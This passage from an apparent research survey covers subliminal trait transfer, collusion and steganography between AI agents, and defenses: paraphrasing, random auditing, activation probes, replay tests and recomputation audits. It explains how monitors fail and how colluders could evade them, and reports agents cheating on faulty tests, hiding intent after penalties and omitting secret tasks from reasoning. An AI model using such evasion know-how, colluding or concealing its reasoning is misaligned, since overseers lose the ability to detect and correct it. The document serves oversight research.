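Prasanna and colleagues tested paraphrasing on data that also taught something useful. A Qwen model with a hidden preference for owls, wolves or elephants answered general requests and olympiad math problems. The researchers removed answers that mentioned or hinted at the animal and trained a Llama model on the rest. In some runs, the same Llama model paraphrased the prompts or the answers before it was trained on any of the Qwen model's data.

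| Text rewritten | Student names the animal | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| Prompts only | 22% | 78% |
| Answers, in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| Answers, in one pass | 5% | 53% |

Rewriting the prompts left the math intact because it didn't change the teacher's solutions, but it left most of the preference. Rewriting whole answers almost eliminated the preference but also removed much of what the student was supposed to learn. The paraphraser often shortened long solutions, and Prasanna and colleagues think it also overwrote some of the methods that made the teacher better at math. Rewriting in chunks was a reasonable compromise. It removed about two-thirds of the preference and lowered accuracy by four points.

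Paraphrasing prompts was less reliable in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026). Student models learned from a teacher model's written reasoning on school math problems, and many still acquired the animal preference after paraphrasing. However, the paraphrasing altered only the standard instructions around each problem, a much lighter change than rewriting the teacher's reasoning.

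Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success with a change to the training itself, a penalty on early drift from the original model's outputs. In the math setting, the penalty cut the average rise in the probability of naming the animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, while the gain in math accuracy fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, who found that penalties increased transfer. However, Feng and colleagues tuned each student's learning rate to get the most transfer, which is closer to a worst case, whereas Yanagisawa and colleagues kept the rate fixed. The kind and timing of the penalty also differed, so these results don't show whether penalties help in general.

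### When the trait is in the meaning

Ordinary prose gives a teacher model more ways to express a trait than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a preference could pass between model families through filtered everyday answers, a transfer that shared starting weights can't explain. The preference could also survive paraphrasing by another model, though usually in weaker form.

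A more likely explanation is that the filtered answers still contain faint traces of the subject. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted each answer into a point in an embedding space and subtracted the point for a clean answer to the same prompt. They then averaged the differences over the whole dataset. The average pointed toward words related to the hidden subject. For a dataset biased toward Catholicism, the nearest words included "spirituality" and "religion". On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 when the researchers had clean answers from the same teacher and 0.46 when they didn't know which model the teacher was.

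These traces lie partly in the choice of what to say, *H*(*M*), which a faithful paraphraser preserves. Checking answers one by one may find nothing even when the dataset as a whole has a clear bias, because no single answer need look suspicious. Avidan Shah and colleagues (2026) use the term "covert influence" for all transfer through data with little or no visible trace of the trait. According to Jürß and Liò, Shah and colleagues separate a semantic effect, which can cross between models, from the non-semantic effect in classic subliminal learning. Paraphrasing should work better against the non-semantic effect, provided the paraphraser doesn't have the trait.

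### A paraphraser with its own bias

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a model with a trait can pass it on by paraphrasing unrelated text. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a favorite animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects. A judge model discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and the researchers trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on the rest. When the paraphraser's favorite was the dolphin, students named the dolphin 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral paraphraser did. The effect was 11 points for eagles and under 4 for the other three animals, and it wasn't statistically significant for owls.

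Even text that contradicted the preference transmitted it. When the model with a preference for dolphins faithfully paraphrased insults about them, its student favored dolphins by 18 points more than the control. Neutral paraphrases of the same sentences had no significant effect, so the insults themselves weren't responsible. A second judge found that fewer than 0.5 percent of the accepted paraphrases softened or reversed the insult. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that subtle differences in meaning could remain, but these would have to outweigh sentences that openly express dislike.

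A paraphraser can remove one model's signal and add its own. The earlier advice to use a model too weak to decode hidden messages doesn't address this risk, because a paraphraser can add its signal without decoding anything. If it has an unwanted trait and shares its starting weights with the student, every faithful rewrite is another training example from a biased teacher. Choosing a paraphraser from another model family should reduce the risk from shared weights, but not any bias in the meaning of what it writes.

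### Regenerating the data

A developer can discard the teacher's answers and have an unbiased model write new ones, which is the training-data equivalent of resampling from an independent source. The control groups in these experiments show what this would achieve, because their teachers had no preference to pass on. But the developer loses whatever the original teacher did better, as when GPT-3.5 wrote new reasoning in place of GPT-4's. The new model may also have unwanted traits, which are hard to rule out without knowing what to look for.

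Replacing only part of the data preserves more of the teacher's skill. Prasanna and colleagues replaced 5, 10 or 20 percent of the teacher's answers with answers the Llama model gave before its training. Replacing more answers weakened the animal preference but also reduced the improvement in math, so mixing offered no better trade-off than using the teacher's data alone. Schrodi and colleagues had found that mixing data from several teachers with different biases reduced transfer, but Prasanna and colleagues doubt that developers will often have several equally capable teachers whose biases are unrelated.

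### Why clean data is not harmless noise

Both mixing experiments suggest that adding clean data at worst wastes some training. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean, contrasting examples can strengthen the effect of some poisoned data (data that instills an unwanted behavior).

An everyday example shows how this is possible. Someone who gets a rash whenever they eat curry at one restaurant can't tell whether to blame the curry or the restaurant. If they then eat curry elsewhere many times without a rash, they will blame the restaurant. The meals without a rash help identify the cause rather than diluting the evidence. Clarke and colleagues propose a similar explanation, based on a simple regression model. Poisoned examples may share both a task and some distinguishing feature, and nothing in them shows which one goes with the behavior.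 Clean examples of the same task without the feature allow the model to associate the behavior with the feature alone.

Random noise, by contrast, is independent of the signal. In the binary symmetric channel, raising the flip rate toward 50 percent always lowers capacity. Clean examples that differ systematically from the poisoned ones aren't independent of the signal, so the share of poisoned data is not a reliable measure of danger. A developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone and finds nothing wrong can't conclude that the batch will be safe in a larger mixture. The developer has to test a model trained on the whole mixture, using prompts that resemble each part of it, because the behavior may appear only when the distinguishing feature is present.

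## Random auditing: deterrence theory and detection experiments

Unlike paraphrasing, random auditing can in principle discourage signals carried by a message's meaning, because it relies on the risk of discovery. Its success depends on how often the overseer audits, how often those audits detect collusion, and how much the colluders lose if caught.

### The arithmetic of an audit

Game theorists call this an inspection game. Suppose the overseer audits a share *q* of messages and recognizes a hidden one with probability *d*. Each hidden message brings the colluders a gain *g*, which they keep even if the overseer catches them, and detection costs them *L*. A sender that weighs gains against losses will refrain when

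*qdL* > *g*

With *q* = 5 percent and *d* = 20 percent, the overseer catches one hidden message in 100, so the penalty has to exceed 100 times the gain. If *d* is only 0.1 percent, the penalty has to exceed 20,000 times the gain.

If each hidden message is audited with probability *q* and an audit detects it with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one of *n* hidden messages is 1 − (1 − *qd*)ⁿ. For 100 messages and a 5 percent audit rate, this is 63 percent when *d* is 20 percent, but only 0.5 percent when *d* is 0.1 percent. More auditing can't make up for such weak detection, because even auditing every message would give less than a 10 percent chance of catching any of the 100.

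The penalty needed to deter collusion also depends on the length of the payload. Suppose the colluders gain nothing until all 100 messages have arrived. At *d* = 20 percent, they run a 63 percent risk of being caught to earn a single reward, and a penalty of 1.6 times that reward is enough to deter them. A one-bit answer may take only one message, in which case the penalty has to exceed 100 times the reward. Auditing, like noise, therefore protects a large database much better than a yes-or-no secret.

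Audits also flag some honest messages. If this happens with probability *f*, honest senders risk the penalty too, and the condition becomes *q*(*d* − *f*)*L* > *g*. An auditor who guesses at random has *d* = *f*, so no penalty is large enough to make honesty the better choice.

False alarms matter even when *f* is small, because hidden messages may be rare. Suppose 100 out of a million messages are hidden, and the overseer audits 5 percent with *d* = 20 percent and *f* = 1 percent. The audit will catch about one hidden message and flag about 500 honest ones. An overseer who penalized the sender of every flagged message would mostly punish honest agents, so a flag alone justifies only further investigation.

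### Announced rates and secret draws

An overseer who audits every twentieth message checks 5 percent of them, but a sender that notices the pattern can coordinate through the other 19 in each 20. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) require that nobody outside the audit can predict which output will be sampled next or change the odds that a given output is sampled. The simplest way to make the selection unpredictable is to choose at random after the message has been sent.

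Auditing works better when the audit rate is public. Suppose an audit uses 1 unit of the overseer's resources, catching a hidden message is worth 50 units, and *d* is 20 percent. An audit is then worthwhile only if at least 10 percent of messages are hidden. An overseer who decides each day whether to audit has no reason to continue once the share falls below 10 percent, and the colluders can return. In the equilibrium of this game, 10 percent of messages are hidden.

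An overseer who commits to an audit rate in advance can do better. If *g* = 1 and *L* = 200, any rate above 2.5 percent makes collusion unprofitable, at a cost of about 0.025 per message. The audits will then find nothing, but the overseer has to continue them anyway. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe the general version as a security game, in which a defender commits to a randomized strategy and an attacker chooses the best response. Los Angeles International Airport used a system based on this kind of game, called ARMOR. However, classical security games assume perfectly rational players, and a language model may not respond to the odds of being caught at all.

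### Whether a penalty matters to a model

A fine would not deter a model that owns nothing and forgets each conversation. A penalty can still affect the model's behavior if training uses it to change the model's weights, or if it blocks something the model is pursuing, such as the completion of its task. However, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites earlier work in which models penalized for cheating learned to conceal their intent and continued to cheat. Penalizing a model through training therefore risks lowering *d* as well as raising *L*.

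An agent might also respond to news that others have been caught. Vaid tested something close to this with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. The agents could open a record of their teammates' work.

When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 96 percent of agents cheated. When an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, 68 percent cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record (34 percent) also cheated. In a comparable team condition with an empty record, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

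One likely reason is that the record included the cheat, a working example of how to pass the faulty test, which every honest program had failed. An overseer who leaves an intercepted code where other agents can read it may therefore help spread it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better. When an unlabeled record showed one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning was much less effective when the record marked the cheat as accepted, and 82 percent still cheated. Responses also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

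These agents cheated openly, and the line about the audit didn't include their own risk of being audited, so the experiment doesn't measure how a model responds to a known *q*, *d* and *L*. It shows that news of someone else's penalty can be a weak deterrent. An overseer would have to test each model's response before relying on the inequality.

### When colluders can't trust one another

Colluders also have to monitor each other. Two sellers who agree to keep prices high can each earn more by secretly undercutting the other, so the agreement lasts only if each can detect and punish cheating. Noise that obscures evidence of cheating can break the agreement even if the sellers' messages still get through.

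The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analyzed this problem in 1984. In their model, firms agree to restrict output but see only the market price, which also falls when demand happens to be weak. They can sustain the agreement by starting a price war whenever the price drops below a set level. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, but weak demand still sets off price wars. The firms have to fight them, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished. Noise makes collusion less profitable in this model but doesn't necessarily end it.

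A simplified example shows when it does end. Suppose collusion earns each seller 4 more per round than competition, and a seller that cheats gains an extra 3 in that round. A public signal then shows whether anyone cheated, but noise flips it with probability *p*. A bad signal ends the agreement for good, and sellers value the next round at 95 percent of the current one. The agreement is worth

*V* = 4 / (1 − 0.95(1 − *p*))

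to each seller, and cheating costs 0.95(1 − 2*p*)*V* in expected future profit. Without noise, that cost is 76, far more than the gain of 3. At *p* = 25 percent it is 6.6, and at 35 percent it is just under 3, so cheating pays and the agreement fails. A binary symmetric channel with the same flip rate would still carry about 0.07 bits per symbol. Noise can therefore break an agreement well before it closes a channel.

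Sellers that judge each other over many rounds may tolerate more noise by pooling the evidence, but Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz showed in 2007 that this can fail. They considered two firms that sell the same product, receive noisy price information continuously and can change their output very often. The price reflects only total output, so it doesn't show which firm cheated. As the time between decisions shrinks, each decision rests on so little new evidence that mistaken punishments cancel the whole gain from collusion.

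This suggests that an overseer could add noise to the information competing agents get about each other's actions. The method depends on a conflict of interest between the colluders. Copies of one model working for a shared reward have no reason to cheat each other, with or without noise. The noise also harms honest traders, who use the same price information.

### A ceiling on detection from outside

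The auditor's recognition rate *d* is hardest to raise when agents belong to different organizations. Ghanem considers an overseer who can see messages, tool use and timing, but not the weights or private instructions of other companies' models. How well such an overseer can do depends on how much colluding behavior differs from honest behavior. If the relative entropy between the two is *ε*, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, then any test with false alarm rate *f* satisfies

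*d* ≤ *f* + √(*ε*/2)

For example, if *ε* = 0.005, *d* is at most 5 percentage points above the false alarm rate. With *q* = 5 percent, the penalty would then have to exceed 400 times the gain. A code that leaves the distribution of visible behavior unchanged has *ε* = 0, so no test of that behavior alone can detect it better than chance.

However, evidence can accumulate across messages. If messages are independent, their relative entropies add, so 100 messages with *ε* = 0.005 each total 0.5 and raise the ceiling to 50 points above *f*. A patient sender can respond by signaling less per message or spreading the payload over several sessions. Ghanem notes that a detector that starts afresh each session would miss much of this evidence, and suggests linking sessions by the agent's identity, but has not yet measured how much this would help.

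An overseer who keeps checking the same agents will eventually see something suspicious by chance. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, explain how to control this. For each message, the overseer calculates the ratio of its probability under collusion to its probability under honest behavior, then multiplies these ratios. If the overseer raises an alarm only when the product reaches 100, the chance of ever accusing an honest group is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts. Twelve messages that are each 1.5 times as likely under collusion would be enough to raise the alarm, since 1.5¹² is about 130. The guarantee requires an accurate model of honest behavior, and how quickly the overseer detects collusion depends on how well its model of collusion fits the colluding agents' code, which it may never have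 seen.

### Comparing the receiver with an outsider

An auditor who can do more than observe can also look for evidence in the receiver's behavior, since hidden information is useful to the colluders only if it changes what the receiver does. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar and colleagues compare how much a message helps the receiver with how much it helps a trusted outsider of similar ability who doesn't know the code. They call the difference the steganographic gap.

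Suppose a message raises the receiver's accuracy on a question from 25 to 95 percent, and the outsider's from 25 to 32 percent. The gains are 70 and 7 points, so the gap is 63 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalized gap of 0.9, so 90 percent of the message's benefit to the receiver isn't available to the outsider. The auditor doesn't need a sample of innocent messages for comparison, which is useful because models' ordinary reasoning varies so much.

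The researchers tested the measure mostly on encoded reasoning, where one model is both sender and receiver. As they replaced more words in the outsider's copy with a simple cipher and left the receiver's copy readable, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. They then trained three models to track a series of coin flips, one using two codewords, one using four, and one using none.

| Receiver's codewords | Outsider's codewords | Normalized gap |
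|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.92 |
| Two | None | 0.70 |
| Four | Two | 0.29 |

The outsider lacked two codewords in each of the last two comparisons, but the gaps were very different. An auditor therefore can't predict the gap from the size of a codebook and has to measure what the outsider can use.

The choice of outsider also affects the result. A weaker outsider can gain more from plain reasoning than the receiver does, which makes the gap negative. In a test with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the gap was smaller for outsiders based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the receiver's family may partly understand its code, or that the more advanced models' stricter safeguards made them less willing to decode it. In the coin-flip task, outsiders given more time to reason worked out the codewords more often, and the gap shrank.

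The size of the gap depends on the question the auditor asks, so an auditor who picks the wrong question can miss the payload. In one experiment, a cipher scrambled words but left numbers intact. The gap was near zero when the task was to find the answer to a math problem, because the numbers were enough, but large when the task was to tell whether the text contained remarks about being tested.

The measure also does not detect signals that any reader can understand. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, without naming the nationality. The trained model and an untrained outsider then each predicted the loan decision with 88 percent accuracy, so there was no positive gap. This result fits the definition because reading the tone required no secret, but an overseer would still want to know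 about the signal.

The method works only if the auditor can intercept a message, replay it to both models and observe the result safely. The payload must also take effect during the test. A message that tells the receiver what to do next month might produce no gap in a test today.

### A paraphraser that exposes the code

Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to train a small Qwen model as a paraphraser. They trained it to rewrite reasoning from the model with four codewords so as to lower the gap without changing the receiver's answer. Destroying the hidden content would lower the gap but could also change the answer, so the paraphraser had to make the content readable to the outsider.

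It nearly closed the gap, mainly by increasing how much the outsider could learn. A second paraphraser, trained only to preserve task performance and the receiver's answer, did not have this effect. The first paraphraser translates a payload into plain language, whereas ordinary paraphrasing is meant to destroy it. If this method worked more widely, it could raise *d*, because an auditor could read the translated payload.

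The test used only four codewords for heads or tails. Training also required a receiver that already knew the code, which is easy to arrange for encoded reasoning but harder when the receiver belongs to someone else. If the sender changed its code, the overseer might have to retrain. The method also conflicts with Roger and Greenblatt's advice to use a paraphraser too weak to decode the payload, so the overseer needs strong reasons to trust the paraphraser.

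### Rewording a message and watching the partner

The steganographic gap shows what a receiver could learn from a message. Denamganaï tests whether a suspected partner acts on the message's exact wording. The auditor takes a logged prompt, rewords the message inside it without changing its meaning, and replays both versions to the partner. The auditor then replaces the partner with an uninvolved copy of the same model, which sees the same public history but not the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.

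The auditor measures how much rewording changes the probabilities of each model's actions, from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different actions). The score is the partner's change minus the outsider's. If both models respond only to the same plain meaning, rewording should affect neither.

In Denamganaï's simulated market, the score was 0.59 (95 percent interval 0.41 to 0.75) when two of the three sellers used a code carried by a feature of the wording. It was 0.48 when the sender also stated an intention that agreed with the code, and 0.53 when the stated intention contradicted it. Without a code, the scores were between −0.10 and −0.01, even when the sender openly stated its intention or the two sellers shared a reward.

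A monitor that read only the messages did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 found no collusion in any of the 50 markets when it read only the sender's messages. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged 9 of the 10 markets without collusion, because the sellers often discussed minimum prices openly. The replay test doesn't need access to weights or knowledge of the code, but it took about 46 model replies per message tested in the later markets. It is therefore better suited to checking a small random sample or following up a flag than to checking every message.

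The test's main limitation is that it misses a code carried by what the sender chooses to say, because rewording leaves the code intact and the score is zero. The outsider is also a copy of the partner's model, so it may react to a convention stored in their shared weights, which would shrink the score. In the experiment, a script wrote the sender's messages and the partner received the code in its instructions. The result shows that the test can catch a partner following a known kind of code, but not that it would catch a code the agents had developed themselves.

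Denamganaï also excludes colluders that authenticate their messages or expect a replay. Authentication is a problem for any auditor who edits messages or poses as a partner, because an agent that checks who is writing before it responds to a hidden signal will treat the auditor as a stranger and behave normally. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident signed their messages although no audit had prompted them to. Their signatures were visible, and an overseer could have treated unexplained signatures as a reason to investigate. An auditor can replay an unaltered log without forging a message, but the test also needs an altered version for comparison.

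### Reading internal activity

Developers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can also look for evidence with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize patterns in those numbers. Rose and colleagues ran a probe on every agent in a group and combined the scores, because collusion may appear as a subset of agents that differs from the rest.

The researchers trained the probes on committee discussions in which some agents were told to collude, then tested them on blackjack games in which one agent counted cards and secretly told another when to raise its bets. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, the pair invented a new code before each game and hid it in table talk. The best method for each of four open models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives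 a randomly chosen colluding case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, and guessing gives 0.5.

Monitors that read the table talk were much weaker. Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when researchers told it to look for suspicious behavior, a false alarm rate of 100 percent. A Claude Sonnet model that had seen a few examples of the probes' training data still caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

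The probes transferred only partly to collusion that emerged without instructions. In one set of uninstructed episodes, agents mentioned the coordination in only 2 of the 229 episodes where they colluded, so even a better text monitor would have had little evidence to work with. Rose and colleagues conclude that probes trained on instructed collusion may miss signs of collusion that agents develop themselves.

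*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) identified a likely reason. In earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The published type of probe couldn't tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A new probe trained with refusers as honest examples separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model processed.

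Timing can also inflate results. In the committee task, a simple rule that checked whether suspects had voted for the colluders' option reached 0.99 when applied after the vote, but it detected nothing before the vote, when an overseer could still prevent harm. Mohsin and Rahman therefore recommend scoring every attempt, including those that fail, before its outcome is known.

Activations seem to contain some information about the decision itself. The researchers gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices reached an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed. In another test, the researchers trained the collusive goal into the agents' weights, and no prompt mentioned it. Probes identified those agents with an AUROC of 0.995, although they may have detected some other trace of the training.

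For an audit, the detection rate at a low false alarm rate matters more than the AUROC. At 1 percent false alarms, the probe trained on free choices caught 45 percent of attempts. A reader that knew every agent's public position caught 5 percent, partly because in 57 percent of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the target before the vote. If an overseer audited 5 percent of discussions, deterring collusion with the probe would require a penalty more than about 45 times the gain from colluding. With the reader, it would have to be more than about 500 times the gain. Either figure could be worse outside the test, because the false alarm rate did not stay at 1 percent when the researchers reworded the agents' prompts.

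Announcing the audit may also reduce *d*. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Das and colleagues in which colluding agents learned that a probe was monitoring them. The probe still ranked them well, but it caught fewer of them at a fixed alarm threshold. An overseer who publishes the audit rate should therefore measure *d* on agents that know about the audit.

### Recomputing a sample of outputs

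Recomputing a model's outputs is a stricter form of audit, but it addresses a narrower threat. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the servers that run a model and hides the model's weights in its ordinary answers. The company logs every input and output, along with the seed, a number that determines the random choices made while generating text. A separate, trusted server reruns a secret random sample and checks whether the model writes the same words.

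A difference doesn't always reveal tampering. Computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which they add them, so an honest rerun occasionally produces a different token. In the researchers' experiments, rounding affected about 2 percent of tokens. If each of those tokens allows two acceptable choices and the receiver doesn't know the seed, an attacker can hide roughly 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token answer. Going by Roger and Greenblatt's measurements, an ordinary answer of that length contains more than 1,000 bits of entropy.

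The researchers also calculated a worst-case limit from 500 prompts, counting every token the check would accept. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the channel, with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) later reported that an attacker could reduce the slowdown from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

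Random sampling works well here because stealing a model takes so many messages. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in two-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages. If 1 percent of them carry stolen data, a random sample of 0.02 percent of all messages will include about 1,000 that do. The same audit would be much less likely to catch an encryption key leaked over 64 messages. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the trusted server can process the finished text in one pass instead of producing it token by token.

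Recomputation detects tampering with a model's output, but not a payload that the model itself produced. If a model has learned to signal through its wording, an exact rerun reproduces the signal, so the audit finds no discrepancy. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case, along with side channels such as timing. To audit the model itself, the overseer has to change something in the rerun, such as the wording of a message, the agent that reads it or the secret available to the sender.

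## Paraphrasing tests of production reasoning models

Paraphrasing can also test whether a model stores information that improves its answers in the wording of its reasoning. If it does, rewriting that reasoning should make the answers worse. If the answers stay as good, the wording probably held nothing important. Developers have run this test on their own commercial models, in which nobody had planted a code, to see whether ordinary training had produced one.

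### A first test on short reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model paraphrased the opening sentences of the reasoning, and the original model then continued the reasoning and gave an answer. The researchers did not paraphrase the ending because it nearly always stated the answer, which any paraphrase would have kept. They also did not give the second model the question, so it couldn't improve the reasoning by steering it toward the right answer. Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy on almost all the question sets.

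This is weak evidence, because written reasoning hardly helped the model on most of the problem sets. It raised accuracy by 15 points on algebra problems, but by less than 5 points on six of the other sets, and it lowered accuracy on the last. Where reasoning adds only 2 points, a hidden code can't account for many more. The reasoning was also only about four sentences long, and the model could have started a new code in the sentences it wrote after the paraphrase.

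### Ten thousand math scratchpads

Newer reasoning models work through a problem in a scratchpad that can run to thousands of words. Reinforcement learning rewards them for reaching the right answer, so they might learn to reason in a code if plain English is a slow way to record intermediate steps. In 2025 Roger, by then at Anthropic, tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done this.

Roger collected 10,000 scratchpads in which an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, had solved math problems correctly, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then trained one copy of the base model, the version from before reinforcement learning, on the original scratchpads and another on the paraphrases. If the originals contained a useful code, the copy trained on paraphrases would have had less chance to learn it and should have scored lower.

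The two copies' scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, differed by only about 1.4 percentage points. Answering without reasoning lowered scores by more than 50 points. Roger also trained a weaker base model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. It did no better than when it answered directly, so extra computation without meaningful text did not help.

The copy of the base model trained on the originals did almost as well as the model that had written them. Even if 10,000 examples were too few for the copy to learn a code, that code could explain little of the original model's performance. Four weaker base models scored much lower overall, but also did about as well with paraphrases as with originals.

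Roger also tried a crude form of noise injection on one of the weaker models, deleting words at random from the training scratchpads. Deleting 5 percent of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20 percent lowered it a lot. At 20 percent, accuracy did not differ significantly between original and paraphrased scratchpads, although the originals should have lost more accuracy if they contained a fragile code. Roger considers the result ambiguous because base models have trouble learning from badly damaged text.

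### Why not paraphrase while the model thinks?

A more direct test would reword each paragraph as the model writes it, so that the model never uses its own wording. Roger tried this briefly and found the results hard to interpret. Just asking the model to divide its thoughts into tagged blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered accuracy on MATH by 7 percent. Continuing from text in an unfamiliar style may also distract a model.

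*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* proposes training a model without a paraphraser and adding one only in deployment. If performance held up, the developer could be fairly confident that the deployed model wasn't relying on a code. But Roger's result suggests that a model that doesn't use a code could also fail this test, because paraphrasing interrupts its scratchpad. A fairer test, which Roger suggested, would be to first train the model on scratchpads divided into blocks, then measure its accuracy with and without paraphrasing.

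A paraphraser can also lower accuracy by damaging the reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to check whether paraphrased reasoning was still logically equivalent to the original. In science, 98 percent of samples passed, compared with 93 percent in math and 92 percent in logic. Some of the samples that failed had lost subtle points in the argument. A small drop in accuracy after paraphrasing therefore does not prove that the reasoning contained a hidden code.

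### From a small gap to a ceiling

We can't conclude anything from Roger's small gap without knowing how much of a possible code the paraphraser would have destroyed. If a model stores a bit by choosing between a bulleted and a numbered list, a paraphraser that always swaps the two preserves the bit, while one that standardizes or randomizes the format removes it. Roger told his paraphraser to follow certain formatting rules and sampled its output with some randomness, so it probably did a mixture of these.

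From reading the paraphrases, he judged that they had broken at least 20 percent of the links between form and content. If the loss of accuracy is proportional to the share of links broken, breaking all of them would cost at most five times the measured gap:

1.4 points ÷ 0.2 = 7 points

Seven points is small compared with the 50 or more that reasoning added. Roger said a gap of about 5 points in a future model would worry him a great deal, because the same calculation would give an upper limit of 25 points.

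The ceiling is a rough estimate. The 20 percent figure is a judgment, and at 5 percent the ceiling would be 28 points. The gap is also uncertain because of sampling error. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, as large as the gap itself. The data are compatible with a true gap of 4 points, which would put the ceiling at 20. Roger tested every copy on the same questions, which should reduce the error somewhat.

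Proportionality is the most doubtful assumption. A code with enough redundancy could lose a fifth of its links and still work. Roger raised the related problem that a small part of the visible reasoning might account for most of the gain in accuracy, so the model could be encoding much more than the accuracy figures indicate.

Another limitation is that the experiment shows only that the copies didn't need encoded reasoning. The original model may still have used it to discover good methods during reinforcement learning, which a copy could imitate in plain language. The paraphrased scratchpads would then work well even though the original had used a code. Roger thought this would be surprising, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

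Researchers can strengthen the test by trying it on a model known to have a code. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) does this with models trained to encode their reasoning or to reason internally, and compares the probabilities they assign before and after paraphrasing. If a paraphraser can't disrupt a planted code, its failure to disrupt anything in a commercial model is only weak evidence that the model has no code.

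### Other tasks and other signals

Roger chose math because it is one of the few areas where written reasoning helps a great deal, and because companies do so much reinforcement learning on it. A code that makes reasoning more efficient would be likely to show up there, but one that conceals something would be more likely where training penalizes what the model writes, for example when a monitor lowers the reward for scratchpads that mention cheating. The scratchpads in Roger's test also came from a setting that allowed fairly long reasoning, and a tighter limit would encourage more compressed reasoning.

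The paraphraser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came from the same company and model family as the model under test, so it might have preserved a hidden code if both had learned the same one. Roger would be very surprised if this had happened, but he agreed that other paraphrasers were worth trying. His attempt to use the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku failed because it would not reliably paraphrase long texts.

Anwar and colleagues object that no paraphrasing test can reveal a signal that survives paraphrasing, which is one reason they developed the steganographic gap. For example, a model that wants to comply with a dubious request might write a respectable argument for doing so, and a faithful paraphrase of that argument would still lead it to comply. Roger said that such reasoning worried him more than codes in the wording. He guessed that current models did little of either, but his experiment tested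 only for the codes.

### The same test on a much stronger model

Anthropic has since repeated the experiment on newer models. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic describes training the base model on 9,000 math transcripts that contained either the original scratchpads or Claude Sonnet 4's paraphrases of them. The originals came from a checkpoint saved after most of the reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card, training on either version produced a score of about 86 percent on an internal math benchmark, compared with 16 percent for empty scratchpads.

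The two scores differed by about 0.2 points. Roger's factor of five would put the ceiling at about 1 of the 70 points that reasoning added, before allowing for sampling error. This is better evidence than the 2025 result, since Mythos Preview was much more capable and Anthropic considered very large amounts of reinforcement learning a likely cause of encoding. The test still covers only math without tools, and the paraphraser was again a Claude model.

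Anthropic also cautions that a model that doesn't use a code may still leave relevant information out of its scratchpad. When asked in tests to complete a second task secretly, the model often kept to the official task in its scratchpad and didn't name the secret one.

### Can models encode when asked?

A model might show no sign of encoding because it can't encode or because nothing has led it to. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., ICLR 2026) tested ability directly by asking frontier models of the time to pass hidden messages and to hide steps of reasoning.

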